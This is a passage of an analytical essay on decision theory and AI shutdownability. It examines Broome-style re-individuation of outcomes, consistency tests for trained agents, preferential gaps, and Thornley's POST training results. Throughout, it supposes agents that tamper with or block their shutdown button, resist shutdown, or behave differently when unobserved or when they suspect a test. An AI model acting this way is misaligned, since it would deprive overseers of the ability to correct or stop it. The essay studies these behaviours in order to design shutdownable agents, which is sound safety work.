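The philosopher John Broome argued in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that some principle must limit which differences between outcomes can matter. Hadrien Mamou reconstructs the argument in *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory*. In the argument's example, Maurice prefers staying home over visiting Rome, visiting Rome over mountaineering, and mountaineering over staying home. These preferences look cyclic, but Maurice explains that staying home when he could have gone mountaineering would make him look like a coward. If staying home in that case is a different outcome from staying home when the alternative was Rome, his preferences are transitive.

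Maurice's explanation is reasonable, but Broome objects that if an agent may always split an outcome in two, transitivity never excludes any pattern of choice. He offers two remedies. One is to count outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The other is to let agents split outcomes however they like, but require them to be indifferent between outcomes when the difference could not make a preference rational.

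Each of Broome's remedies excludes most deviation-count orderings. It is hard to see why anyone would care which way the machine in the earlier example twitched, since its twitches affected nothing else. Under the first remedy, two trajectories that differ only in a twitch are therefore the same outcome, and under the second, the machine must be indifferent between them. An observer can no longer explain the pattern of twitches by saying that the machine prefers it.

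An agent that cares about how it reaches an end is a harder case. Suppose it can finish with the same 5 facts whether it leaves its shutdown button alone or blocks it. People often care about such differences. Someone may want to win a chess tournament but not by cheating, even if nobody would ever find out. Similarly, there are good reasons to prefer leaving a decision about shutdown to the people in charge. So Broome's principle allows the agent to distinguish the two trajectories and prefer the one in which it leaves the button alone. The principle gives the axioms content, but it does not support the theorems' assumption that the agent doesn't mind tampering.

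In addition, Broome's principle concerns what an agent could rationally care about, whereas developers want to know what a particular trained agent will do. Few people would call an option's position in the prompt a good reason to choose it, but a developer who left position out of the domain would poorly predict the choices of several models that Wang and colleagues tested.

Mamou's view that outcomes should include whatever the agent cares about is a better rule for prediction, but someone then has to find out what the agent cares about. Dreier's remedy was to ask the person. Maurice would have to compare mountaineering with staying home when the alternative to staying home was Rome, a choice he could never actually face.

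Mamou replies with the example of Mauricette, whose preferences form the same cycle for a different reason. She gets homesick in Rome if she knows she could have stayed at home. Dreier's question to Maurice would reveal nothing about her, because it is about staying home and the relevant difference is in Rome. An observer of a trained agent has the same difficulty on a larger scale, since a test for one distinction can miss another that the observer hasn't thought of.

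### The dilemma

A defender of the shutdown theorems who relies on Completeness and Transitivity therefore faces a dilemma. The two conditions exclude no policy if preferences may rank full trajectories. If preferences may rank only something narrower, say numbers of facts, the conditions exclude many policies, but the defender then needs evidence about the particular agent to show that its preferences over that narrower thing are complete and transitive.

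Thornley's framework uses the wide domain, because its trajectories include the agent's past actions. Soares and colleagues also defined their agent's utility on complete histories of a three-step model. The narrowing in Thornley's theorems comes from other conditions, such as Pareto Indifference, which in effect lets preferences depend only on the utilities at each timestep and the time of shutdown.

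The best answer to the dilemma is that designers and training supply the domain. Training makes some mathematically possible agents more likely than others. If developers reward an agent only for the number of facts it finds, the even-day collector will do badly, because it rests on day 3 when it could have found another fact. Training will tend to remove such habits, just as Grace expected pressure on an agent to make it more coherent. An observer who knows how developers trained the agent can then reasonably expect it to have fairly consistent preferences over numbers of facts.

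This answer is good evidence that the agent will care about facts, but much weaker evidence that it will care about nothing else. Suppose two policies find equally many facts in every training episode, but one never touches the button's wire and the other moves it out of the way. Both earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favour either policy. What the agent learns about wires will depend on other things, such as which policy is easier to learn. If the developers also reward the agent for following instructions, they have themselves made its conduct part of the domain.

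Thorstad raises a similar difficulty for the informal argument that AI systems will resist shutdown because staying on helps with almost any goal. An agent may have several goals, including respecting human preferences. Staying on may help with one goal without helping with all of them taken together, depending on what the other goals are and how much weight the agent gives them.

A narrow domain also rules out, by assumption, an agent that prefers not to manipulate its button. If outcomes are final states, total facts, or facts per timestep with the time of shutdown, then trajectories that differ only in what the agent did at the button, such as a failed attempt to manipulate it that leaves no trace, count as the same outcome because they pass through the same states and contain the same facts. An agent with preferences on any of these domains must be indifferent between such trajectories,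 so it automatically satisfies Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. Adopting such a domain to give Completeness some content therefore also assumes the condition that critics of the First Theorem most want to dispute. It would then be circular to cite the theorem as evidence that the agent will tamper.

The mixed domain avoids this problem. Suppose preferences rank only pairs that record how many facts the agent found and whether it tampered with its button, and that more facts are better when the tampering status is the same. The agent first leaves the button alone and finishes with 2 facts when it could have tampered and finished with 5. Later it tampers and finishes with 3 facts when it could have left the button alone and finished with 2. If both choices reveal strict preferences, then by Transitivity the agent prefers tampering with 3 facts to tampering with 5, which contradicts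 the assumption that more facts are better. So the axioms exclude this policy but still allow agents that dislike tampering.

Consistent choices on this domain can also be informative. If the agent leaves the button alone when tampering would bring 3 extra facts and tampers when it would bring 10, its dislike of tampering is worth between 3 and 10 extra facts. A developer could use that estimate to judge which situations are dangerous.

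The estimate holds only if those two features determine the agent's choices. Developers can partly check this by giving the agent the same choice in different circumstances, such as after different histories or with different people in the room. If it tampers only when nobody is watching, they will have to add the presence of observers to the domain. They may then need to add other features, and the axioms exclude fewer policies with each addition.

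## Requiring the same preference whatever else is on offer

Another reply leaves the outcomes unchanged and relies on Thornley's Option Set Independence, which requires a preference between X and Y to hold whatever else is available. A single choice cannot establish such a preference, because the agent may have favoured X only while some third option was present. Two choices can also contradict each other, as when the agent chooses X over Y from one set of options and Y over X from another.

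Transitivity rules out little unless an agent's preferences must stay the same whatever else is on offer. Suppose an agent chooses between tasks two at a time and takes A over B, B over C, and C over A. If its preferences may change with the option set, each may hold only for its own pair. They form a cycle only if each carries over to the other sets.

### What conflicting choices look like

Option Set Independence is about preferences, but an observer sees choices. Sen formulated two conditions that apply directly to choices. Bradley calls them set contraction and set expansion.

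- Contraction: if the agent would choose an option from a set, it would also choose it from any smaller set that still contains it.
- Expansion: if the agent would choose either of two options from a set, then in any larger set it would choose both or neither.

Two choices are enough to break either condition.

| | From A and B, the agent would choose | From A, B and C, the agent would choose |
|---|---|---|
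| Breaks contraction | only A | only B |
| Breaks expansion | either A or B | only A |

Both records also break the weak axiom of revealed preference. For an observer who knows what the agent would choose from every pair, the weak axiom is equivalent to contraction and expansion together. Suppose two sets both contain A and B, and the agent would choose A from one and B from the other. By contraction, it would choose either one when they are the only options. By expansion, it would then also choose A from any larger set from which it would choose B, which is what the weak axiom requires.

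A failure of contraction is much better evidence against Option Set Independence than a failure of expansion. Bradley gives an example in which expansion fails only because the agent can't compare some of its options. Suppose the fact-discovering agent prefers a long trajectory with 4 facts to a long one with 3, but has a preferential gap between each of these and a short trajectory with 3 facts. Given only the short trajectory and the long one with 3 facts, it might choose either. If the long trajectory with 4 facts is also available, it might still choose the short one but would no longer choose the long one with 3. Its choices violate expansion, and so the weak axiom, although its preferences haven't changed. An observer who used the weak axiom to test Option Set Independence would wrongly fail the kind of agent that Thornley hopes to train.

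An agent that is willing to choose any option to which it prefers no available alternative will satisfy contraction, whether or not its preferences have gaps. If it prefers nothing in a large set to X, it also prefers nothing in any subset of that set to X.

The inference from a failure of contraction still depends on what counts as a preference. In Thornley's original framework, an agent that is indifferent between A and B may choose A when they are the only options and B when C is also available. His later definition treats preference as reliable choice, so these two choices conflict if both are reliable. The agent then prefers A to B when they are the only options, and by Option Set Independence it also prefers A to B when C is available. It therefore couldn't choose B, because an agent never chooses an option when it strictly prefers another available one.

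### How often a random agent would pass

Passing a consistency test is informative only if an agent with no stable preferences would probably fail it. Suppose an agent chooses between every pair of n tasks by flipping a fair coin. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so there are 2^(n(n − 1)/2) equally likely patterns of choice. A pattern without a cycle ranks the tasks from best to worst, and each of the n! possible rankings produces exactly one such pattern. The chance that the agent's choices contain no cycle is therefore n!/2^(n(n − 1)/2).

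| Tasks | Pairs | Patterns of choice | Patterns without a cycle | Chance of no cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | about 12% |
| 6 | 15 | 32,768 | 720 | about 2% |

With three tasks, a coin-flipping agent usually passes, so a pass is very weak evidence of stable preferences. With six it nearly always fails.

Larger option sets make the test more demanding. If the experimenter also offers all three tasks together, there are 8 × 3 = 24 possible patterns of choice, and only 6 fit a ranking, because the agent must choose its top-ranked task from the trio. The chance that random choices pass falls from 75% to 25%. With four tasks and a choice from each of the 11 sets of two or more, it falls to 1 in 864.

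An agent that always takes the task at the top of the list has no more interest in the tasks than one that flips a coin. If the experimenter lists the tasks alphabetically, this agent will pass with any number of them and will seem to like tasks that come early in the alphabet. If the experimenter shuffles each list, it is as likely as a coin flipper to produce a cycle. Some of the models that Wang and colleagues tested tended to take the top task, so shuffling is necessary.

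### Writing the option set into the outcome

A critic can make any of these records consistent by including the option set in the description of each outcome. In the cycle above, "doing A when the alternative was B" and "doing A when the alternative was C" become two different outcomes. The three choices now involve six outcomes, each of which appears in only one option set. If each chosen outcome scores 1 and each refused outcome scores 0, the resulting ordering is complete and transitive, and it fits every choice.

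Option Set Independence also holds, because no two of these outcomes are available together in more than one option set. The method works for any number of tasks and option sets of any size. With six tasks and 15 pairs, it replaces 6 outcomes with 30, which lowers the chance of detecting a violation in a coin flipper's choices from 98% to zero.

Thornley's trajectories may already record which actions were available. They include every state of the environment, and in models like his the state normally settles which actions are available. When it does, a choice between two actions and a choice among three happen in different states and lead to different trajectories. Option sets that the agent meets one after another along the same path still share a trajectory. But in a deterministic environment, a deterministic policy cannot make contradictory choices along one path, by the earlier argument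 about branching trajectories.

So on full trajectories, Option Set Independence excludes no more than Completeness and Transitivity do. To make it exclude more, a defender has to say that doing A is the same outcome whether or not C was available, which restricts what counts as an outcome. The two replies therefore depend on each other much more than they first appear to.

### Good reasons to respond to the option set

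Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the agent's objectives, values or norms. In his best-known example, a dinner guest politely leaves the last apple in the basket, but would have taken one if there had been two.

If the outcome is only what she gets, she chooses nothing over the apple when there is one apple, and that same apple over nothing when there are two. These choices violate contraction, yet her behaviour is not odd.

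In *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, Bossert and Suzumura (2008) try to reconcile this example with the usual theory. They represent a norm as a list of pairs, each made up of a set of options and an option that the norm forbids choosing from that set. The agent chooses the best of the options that are still allowed. The guest prefers an apple to nothing throughout, but her norm forbids taking the last one. If the list is empty, their model reduces to the traditional one.

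This is a natural account of the guest, but it doesn't limit which norms an observer may ascribe. An observer could ascribe a norm that forbids everything except what the agent chose. Every set of choices would then fit, even if the agent were indifferent between all the options. Bossert and Suzumura don't claim that every such norm is desirable. They aim to show how to accommodate a norm that one already has reason to ascribe. For a trained agent, that reason has to come from somewhere else, such as knowledge of the rules its developers taught it.

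An observer can also include just one feature of the option set in the description of the outcome, instead of the whole set. Suppose the guest attends six dinners, at which the basket holds from one to six apples, and each time she either takes an apple or doesn't. There are 64 possible patterns of choices.

| Outcomes distinguish | Patterns that fit a strict preference | Chance that a coin flipper fits |
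|---|---|---|
| Apple or nothing | 2 | about 3% |
| Apple, last apple or nothing | 4 | about 6% |
| Apple or nothing, and the number of apples in the basket | 64 | 100% |

Adding the feature "last apple" explains her behaviour and barely weakens the test. It still excludes a guest who takes an apple from a basket of two, refuses one from a basket of three and takes one from a basket of four. A re-description should therefore be judged by how many patterns of choice it allows, and one that allows every pattern is worthless as a test.

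In Sen's other example, by contrast, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea rather than stay at home, but stays at home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. The extra option changes what he believes about tea at that house. Bossert and Suzumura treat tea in a house without cocaine as better than staying at home, and tea in a house with cocaine as worse.

Thornley's framework can handle this case because his lotteries use the agent's own probabilities. Suppose the guest values tea in a house without cocaine at 3, staying at home at 2 and tea in a house with cocaine at 1. If he initially thinks there is an 80% chance that the house has no cocaine, tea is worth 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6, and he accepts. Once the acquaintance offers cocaine, tea is worth 1, and he stays at home. He has compared staying at home with two different lotteries, so he has not violated Option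 Set Independence.

If an experimenter adds "delete the activity log" to a list of ordinary tasks, an AI agent may conclude that someone is testing it, and its choice among the ordinary tasks may change. An observer who doesn't know that the agent's beliefs have changed would see a preference that depends on which options are offered.

### An agent with a correcting term

Armstrong's proposed agent, whose utility function contains a correcting term, seems to violate Option Set Independence in a way that matters for shutdown. Suppose that shutting down now would leave the agent with 2 facts and staying on would leave it with 5. The correcting term adds 3 to the value of shutdown, so shutting down and staying on are both worth 5. Prevent, Leave and Cause then all score 5, whatever their effect on the probability that the button is pressed, so the agent has no reason to interfere with the button.

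In another situation, the same shutdown leaves the agent with 2 facts, but staying on would bring it to 50, so the correcting term must now add 48. The agent is indifferent between shutdown and 5 facts in the first situation and between shutdown and 50 facts in the second, yet it prefers 50 facts to 5. If its preferences didn't depend on which options were available, Transitivity would make it indifferent between 5 and 50. So we must drop Option Set Independence, as Thornley concludes.

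An observer might not be able to tell this agent from one with a preferential gap between shutdown and any number of facts. The agent with the gap would also lack a preference between shutdown and 5 facts or between shutdown and 50, and would reliably choose 50 over 5. The two agents match in all three pairwise comparisons, but the first violates Option Set Independence and the second violates Completeness.

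Armstrong's agent meets all three conditions of the Second Theorem if we treat "shutdown when staying on would have brought 5 facts" and "shutdown when staying on would have brought 50" as different outcomes, worth 5 and 50. A single complete, transitive ordering then fits the agent, and the theorem's conclusion is true of it. For example, it prefers 50 facts to the shutdown worth 5. But it never faces that choice, because whenever 50 facts are available, the shutdown on offer is the one worth 50. Whether the agent escapes the theorem or satisfies it harmlessly therefore depends on how the observer describes shutdown, though the agent behaves the same way at the button under either description.

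### What counterfactual behaviour adds

Shah's later concession concerned what an observer can learn from a system's behaviour in other circumstances. He made it in the comments on Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, which sets out the argument about exploitable agents. In the same comments, the researcher John Wentworth wrote that it was "wildly misleading" to claim that all behaviour fits expected-utility maximization. He thought the claim was true only if outcomes are defined trivially, for example as whole histories of the universe. He added that even this definition works less well for someone who specifies a system's full counterfactual behaviour, meaning what it would do in circumstances that don't arise.

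Shah agreed that expected-utility maximization is not vacuous once counterfactual behaviour is known, but he didn't think this rescued the abstract argument he had attacked. Someone who knows what a particular system would do in many circumstances can reason about how goal-directed it is, but that is much more information than the abstract argument supplies. He also granted Wentworth's point about particular systems. An E. coli bacterium has to use limited resources efficiently while it looks for food, and those resources are usually obvious, so the axioms make real predictions about it.

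Shah concedes too much about counterfactual behaviour. A policy already specifies counterfactual behaviour, and the deviation-count ordering fits all of it. An observer who knew what the even-day collector would do at every point in its environment would still find no violation.

Conflict becomes possible in a narrower kind of counterfactual, where the agent could reach the same outcome from a different option set. Suppose that on day 2 the collector works when its options are to work or rest, but rests when it could also recharge. If the two trajectories that end in work count as one outcome and the two that end in rest count as another, no single ordering fits both choices as strict preferences. The deviation count also fails, because the policy no longer gives a single action at that point. If the trajectories record whether recharging was available, there are two points instead of one,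 and the count works again.

Wentworth is therefore right about outcomes such as food or energy, which a bacterium can obtain in many different situations. Counterfactual behaviour constrains the preferences an observer can ascribe over such outcomes, but not over full histories, however much of that behaviour the observer knows.

### Testing fresh copies

Developers can test a trained agent across option sets in a way that nobody can test a person. The woman in Dreier's example had to make her choices on different days, and she remembered the earlier ones. A developer can save an agent's state and start a fresh copy from it for every option set. The copies don't remember one another's choices, and none is more tired or experienced than the rest. Six tasks give 57 option sets of two or more, and testing them all, each in several shuffled orders, takes little compute for most software agents.

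Giving each choice to a fresh copy of the agent rules out re-descriptions that rely on memory or the passage of time. A critic can no longer explain a cycle by saying that the agent had already done A and wanted a change. But each copy's input must still include its options, so the inputs differ, and a critic can still explain the cycle by appealing to the list of options.

One such explanation is that the agent misread the list. Kops and Tsakas (2026) model this mathematically, without experiments, in *Choice via AI*. An AI system recommends an option from a menu but may be wrong about what is on it. For instance, a system asked for the most interesting economics paper on political polarization may recommend one from a political science journal because it understands "economics" too broadly. In the model, the system interprets each menu as some set of options and recommends its favourite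 from that set according to a fixed strict ranking. The main assumption, monotonicity, is that if one menu contains another, the system's interpretation of the larger menu contains its interpretation of the smaller.

Kops and Tsakas show that choices fit this model exactly when they avoid a certain kind of cycle across nested menus. Some choices that violate the weak axiom fit the model, so choices can look inconsistent even when the preferences behind them are stable. The choices may still not be enough to identify those preferences. In one of their three-option examples, the system's recommendations show that it ranks x above y but don't show where it ranks z. A system's recommendations could therefore match what its user wants even if its ranking does not.

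The model also implies a simple check. Suppose again that an agent takes A from the pair A and B, and B from the trio. To explain this by misreading:

1. The agent's interpretation of the pair includes A, since it chose A. By monotonicity, so does its interpretation of the trio.
2. It chose B from the trio, so it ranks B above A.
3. It didn't choose B from the pair, so its interpretation of the pair must have left B out.
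4. By monotonicity, its interpretation of a menu that contains only B must leave B out too.

If a fresh copy takes B when B is the only option, monotone misreading can't explain the reversal. More generally, any agent in this model satisfies the weak axiom if it takes each option when that option is offered alone and never picks something that isn't on the menu. A developer can run these single-option trials with little extra work.

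Their weakness is the monotonicity assumption, which rules out an ordinary mistake. A language model may notice an option in a short list and overlook it in a long one. Shuffling and repeating the long lists, or asking a copy of the model to restate its options before choosing, would help detect this. But the developer would then be relying on evidence about what the agent understood, as well as on its choices.

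Giving every copy the same input does not avoid the problem. Suppose developers tell one copy all 15 pairs of six tasks, ask what it would choose from each, and then draw a pair at random. The agent knows the same things whichever pair comes up, but it has made only one choice, from 32,768 possible plans, and there is no other choice for it to conflict with. To find a cycle in the plan, the developers have to treat its 15 parts as separate choices among the same six tasks, which is the assumption at issue.

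Developers can at least make what happens after the choice the same, whatever other options were on offer. Once the agent has chosen, they can delete the list of options from its context, restore the rest of its saved state, and let it carry out the task. Doing A after refusing only B would then leave the same traces in the agent and its environment as doing A after refusing both B and C. That is good evidence that the difference doesn't affect anything the agent does later.

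Developers can't directly test whether doing A is the same outcome to the agent when C is available as when it isn't. The agent would have to choose between the two, and no single option set can contain both, because C is either available in that choice or it isn't. The developer could instead let the agent choose which option set to receive, as someone might choose between two restaurants. But that is a new choice, and an agent may prefer a larger option set for reasons unrelated to how it ranks A. So developers have to assume that the two situations offer the same outcome, and support that assumption with what they know about the agent's training and with how well the assumption predicts choices from option sets they haven't tried.

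## Whether behaviour can show that an agent lacks a preference

Thornley hopes to keep agents safe to shut down by training them to have preferential gaps between runs of different lengths. The critics' objection threatens this plan as much as it threatens the theorems. If every policy fits some complete ordering, no behaviour could show that an agent has such a gap, so developers trying to train an agent to have one would have no behaviour to aim for or check.

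### Separating a gap from indifference

We can learn little from a single choice about whether an agent has a preference. If the fact-discovering agent chooses a longer run with 3 facts over a run that ends early with 3 facts, it may prefer the longer run. It may also be indifferent, or have a preferential gap between the two, and have picked one arbitrarily.

Repeating the choice helps identify a strict preference, because an agent that prefers long-3 will take it every time. To distinguish indifference from a preferential gap, the experimenter slightly improves one option and repeats the choice.

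| The agent's attitude to short-3 and long-3 | Repeated choice: short-3 or long-3 | Repeated choice: short-3 or long-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers long-3 | always long | always long |
| Indifferent | sometimes each | always long |
| Has a gap | sometimes each | may still be sometimes each |

The experimenter must also check that the agent takes long-4 over long-3, in case it is ignoring the extra fact because it doesn't care about facts. In Thornley's illustration, a complete and transitive agent that prefers more facts can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairs, so random choice in a seventh pair would show that the agent fails at least one of these three conditions.

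As in the consistency tests, the experimenter has to shuffle the options, since an agent without a preference might always take the first one listed.

Real agents also make noisy choices. Suppose a language model takes long-4 over long-3 in 98% of trials and splits evenly between short-3 and long-3. If it chooses by noisy scores, and short-3 and long-3 have the same score, it should also take long-4 over short-3 about 98% of the time. A rate near 50% would instead be good evidence of a gap. But if the model took long-4 over long-3 in only 52% of trials, indifference and a gap would lead to nearly the same result, and the experimenter would need to test a larger improvement.

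Each trial should start from a fresh copy of the agent, because an agent with preferential gaps can have good reason to choose the same option every time after earlier choices. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen proposes that such agents avoid any plan that is worse than another they could have followed earlier. Suppose the agent starts with short-4 and swaps it for long-3, having no preference between them. Someone then offers short-3 in exchange for long-3. The agent has no preference between these either, but accepting would leave it with short-3 when it could have kept short-4, so it declines. An observer who saw only this last choice, however often, would conclude that the agent prefers long-3 to short-3, whereas a fresh copy might take either.

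This rule answers the objection that agents with preferential gaps will trade themselves into worse positions, but it raises the worry that such agents will end up behaving as if their preferences were complete. Petersen proves that they never fully do. If no new options appear, none of an agent's gaps close, and if new options do appear, the number of mutually incomparable options limits how much the gaps can close.

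### What the desired shutdown behaviour reveals

One commenter on Petersen's results argued that the behaviour people want from an agent with a shutdown button already reveals a gap in the agent's preferences. They want an agent that won't spend resources to get the button pressed or to keep it unpressed, but will spend resources to get better results in either case. The commenter claimed that no complete preference ordering fits this pattern.

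Suppose the agent makes these four choices:

1. It has short-3 and declines to pay one fact to swap to long-5, which would leave it with long-4.
2. It has long-3 and declines to pay one fact to swap to short-5, which would leave it with short-4.
3. It takes long-4 over long-3.
4. It takes short-4 over short-3.

Choice 1 shows that the agent doesn't strictly prefer long-4 to short-3, so by Completeness it weakly prefers short-3 to long-4. Choice 2 shows in the same way that it weakly prefers long-3 to short-4. If choices 3 and 4 reveal strict preferences, then short-3 is at least as good as long-4, which is better than long-3, which is at least as good as short-4, which is better than short-3. By Transitivity the agent prefers short-3 to itself, which is impossible.

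This argument works only if the offers are generous. An agent that cares only about the number of facts would also refuse to give up a fact to swap short-3 for long-3, or the reverse, because it would end up with 2 facts instead of 3. A developer who made only such offers would see refusals in both directions and learn nothing about gaps.

Even with generous offers, whether Completeness or Transitivity has failed depends on how one defines preference. Some economists hold that someone lacks a preference between two options if she would stick with whichever is the status quo. On that definition, the four choices reveal a preferential gap. If preferring an option means reliably choosing it, as in Thornley's later work, the agent strictly prefers short-3 to long-4 and long-3 to short-4. The four choices then reveal a cycle of four strict preferences, which violates Transitivity but reveals no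 gap.

The four choices also aren't quite what Thornley wants, as Petersen remarked in reply. An agent that lacks a preference in Thornley's sense would choose between short-3 and long-4 at random, so it would sometimes accept the swap. Thornley wants the agent to refuse a narrower kind of offer, one that would leave it with less whether the run turned out short or long.

Suppose that leaving the button alone gives an even chance of short-3 or long-10. By giving up one fact, whichever run occurs, the agent can raise the chance of the long run to 90%. An agent that maximizes the expected number of facts would do this, because it raises the expected number from 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 10 = 6.5 to 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.3. An agent that maximizes some other expected utility could refuse all such offers, however small the deduction, only if it valued short-3 and long-10 equally. If it refused them for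 every pair of outcomes, it would also have to value short-3 equally with both long-3 and long-4. It would then value long-3 and long-4 equally, which contradicts its preference for more facts. The desired behaviour therefore rules out maximizing expected utility when utility depends only on run length and the number of facts, and more facts are better.

Petersen restated the commenter's argument more generally:

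1. A useful agent that satisfies Completeness and certain other properties won't be safe to shut down.
2. An agent needs those other properties to be useful.
3. So if a useful agent is safe to shut down, its preferences are incomplete.

The argument is valid, but its second premise is doubtful. The First Theorem's other properties include Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, which a useful agent can lack. An agent could be excellent at finding facts and rank all its options, yet never be willing to tamper with its button for any number of facts. An agent that is useful and leaves its button alone is therefore evidence of a gap in its preferences only if we have some reason to rule out an aversion to tampering.

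Petersen also noted that behaviour can reveal that an agent has a gap, reveal that it has none, or reveal neither. The complaint that choices don't determine preferences is about the third case. If an agent keeps choosing randomly after one option is improved, that reveals a gap, on the assumptions above. If a tiny improvement makes it choose reliably, that suggests indifference. A single choice or a habit of taking the top option reveals neither, so an agent that shows no gap in a test may still have one. Petersen's own test was, roughly, whether the agent chooses arbitrarily, though he noted that arbitrary choice is a sign of a gap and isn't by itself what people want at the shutdown button.

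### A gap exists only relative to a domain

In all these arguments, an outcome consists only of the length of the run and the number of facts. If preferences can rank full trajectories, the same behaviour is consistent with a complete ordering.

Suppose the agent chooses at random between short-3 and long-3, and also between short-3 and long-4. When all three are available, it never takes long-3 and chooses at random between the other two. The deviation-count ordering, which ranks trajectories by how often they depart from the agent's policy, gives every option the agent might take a score of 0 and every other option −1. So long-3 scores 0 when long-4 is unavailable and −1 when it is available. These scores would conflict if long-3 were the same outcome in both situations, but the two full trajectories are different, and the ordering is complete and transitive.

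To say that an agent has a gap is therefore to make a claim about its preferences over a particular set of options. For the fact-discovering agent, the claim is that no complete, transitive ordering of combinations of run length and fact total fits its choices if more facts are better. A developer can test this. The advice to train for incomplete preferences then means that the number of facts on offer should affect the agent's choice among runs of the same length but not its choice between lengths. Critics are right that such an agent also has complete preferences over something else, but that doesn't make the advice empty.

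### Whether to define preference as choice

In an online exchange about corrigibility, one participant objected to defining an agent's preferences as just the choices it makes in a given situation. Suppose an agent can swap an archive with 3 facts for one with 2 on Monday, and can move to an archive with 5 on Tuesday only if it made that swap. An expected utility maximizer will swap on Monday. Under the proposed definition, it prefers 2 facts to 3, which sounds wrong.

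The other participant then tried to state what they both agreed on. An observer who sees an agent swap A for B, and then B for an improved version of A, can't tell whether the agent prefers B to A, took B only to get the improved A, or enjoys swapping. We want a theory that predicts when agents will give something up to avoid shutdown, and defining preferences as the choices an agent makes brings us no closer to one. On this view, incomplete preferences matter because one can set up an agent with them that provably won't give anything up to avoid shutdown.

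The Monday example is a problem only for a definition that treats each intermediate holding as an option. On Thornley's definition, preferences rank lotteries over whole trajectories, so the agent's Monday choice is between ending up with 5 facts and ending up with 3. The complaint about prediction is harder to answer. A definition of preference can't predict anything by itself. The proof that an agent won't make a sacrifice also needs Thornley's condition that an agent with no preference between outcomes won't sacrifice anything to shift probability between them. That condition is a substantive claim about how choices in one kind of situation relate to choices in another, and an agent could violate it.

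### How one would test people

Experimenters who want to separate indifference from a gap in people have a few methods available, and none of them is clean.

| Method | Someone who is indifferent | Someone with a gap | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the choice | may vary | may vary | People remember, and try to look consistent |
| Improve one option slightly | takes the improved option | may still vary | The improvement may be too small to notice |
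| Give them one option and offer an improved version of the other | swaps | may keep what they have | People grow attached to what they own |
| Charge a small fee to postpone the choice | refuses to pay | may pay for time to think | They may be waiting for information |

A developer can keep an AI agent's memory of earlier choices from affecting later ones by testing fresh copies of the agent. Checking whether the agent will pay a fee to postpone a choice is a less promising test. People may pay to postpone because deciding is unpleasant or because they expect to make up their minds later, but an agent trained to choose at random has neither reason.

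*Preference Structures* (Nishimura and Ok 2018) offers a theory that allows another method. It describes a person by two rankings. The first contains only the comparisons she is sure about, so it may have gaps. The second records what she chooses from each pair, including the hard cases, so it is complete but may contain cycles. Nobody can observe the first ranking directly. The theory links the two by requiring that if she chooses x over y, and is sure that y is at least as good as z, then she also chooses x over z. The same holds if she is sure that x is at least as good as y and merely chooses y over z.

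This link lets an observer infer preferential gaps from a cycle of choices. Suppose someone chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, and would never choose otherwise. If she were sure that A is at least as good as B, she would choose A over C, since she chooses B over C. But she chooses C over A. The same argument applies to the other two pairs, so she isn't sure about any of them. Someone who defines preference as reliable choice would instead say that she has three clear preferences that violate Transitivity.

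When several sure rankings fit the same choices, Nishimura and Ok show how to recover the least indecisive one. This would also be a sensible rule for a developer who relies on gaps in preference for safety, because it attributes to the agent only the gaps its choices require.

### Training agents to choose lengths at random

Thornley calls the pattern he wants Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. An agent with this pattern may prefer one run to another of the same length, but lacks a preference between any two runs of different lengths. He proves that POST, together with some other conditions, implies Neutrality+. Roughly, this means the agent maximizes expected utility as if it couldn't change the probabilities of the different lengths.

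Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested whether training can produce POST. They adopt Thornley's definition, on which choosing randomly between two options shows a lack of preference. They reject the status quo definition partly because many choices have no status quo. They also argue that a person who chooses A over B 70% of the time presumably has no preference, since otherwise she would be deliberately choosing the worse option 30% of the time. This is plausible for deliberate choices, but someone who prefers A and misreads the options 30% of the time would choose the same way. Their main reason for using Thornley's definition is that it works in the proof that an agent won't give anything up to shift probability between lengths.

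*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (Thornley et al.) defines the neutrality of a policy as the Shannon entropy of its distribution over run lengths, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each length. With two lengths, an even split scores 1, a 70–30 split 0.88 and a 90–10 split 0.47, while always choosing the same length scores 0. A second score, usefulness, is the expected fraction of the available reward that the agent collects, given the length of its run.

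Their simplest agents are small neural networks that move around a 5 × 5 grid collecting coins. Each episode ends after a set number of steps, but the agent can delay this by stepping on a button. In one grid, an agent that ignores the button can reach a coin worth 2, and one that presses it can reach a coin worth 4.

The agents play each grid 32 times in a row, and the reward for each play is the product of two parts. The first is the number of coins collected divided by the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length, so the best short run and the best long run both score 1. The second is λ^(a − (i − 1)/k), where i is the number of the current play, a is how often the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of lengths available, and λ is a constant below 1. With two lengths and λ = 0.9, an agent that chose the long run in each of its first ten plays has its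 score multiplied by 0.59 if it chooses the long run again, and by 1.69 if it chooses the short run. Every play looks the same to the agent, so it can't keep count and alternate, and it does best by choosing at random.

Cullen and colleagues also trained a language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written versions of the choice. They compared all these agents with default agents that got the ordinary reward for coins. The scores below come from grids and prompts that the agents had not seen in training. PPO and A2C are standard reinforcement learning algorithms.

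| Agent | Usefulness, default | Usefulness, trained for POST | Neutrality, default | Neutrality, trained for POST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained with PPO | 0.667 | 0.742 | 0.000 | 0.747 |
| Network trained with A2C | 0.635 | 0.742 | 0.000 | 0.769 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.966 |

If the PPO agent split its choices the same way in every grid, a score of 0.747 would correspond to choosing one trajectory length about 79% of the time. On 1,000 test prompts, the default language model always pressed the button and took the larger coin. The model trained for POST did so 436 times, took the best short run 564 times, and never chose an inferior option.

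### What the results show about the agents' preferences

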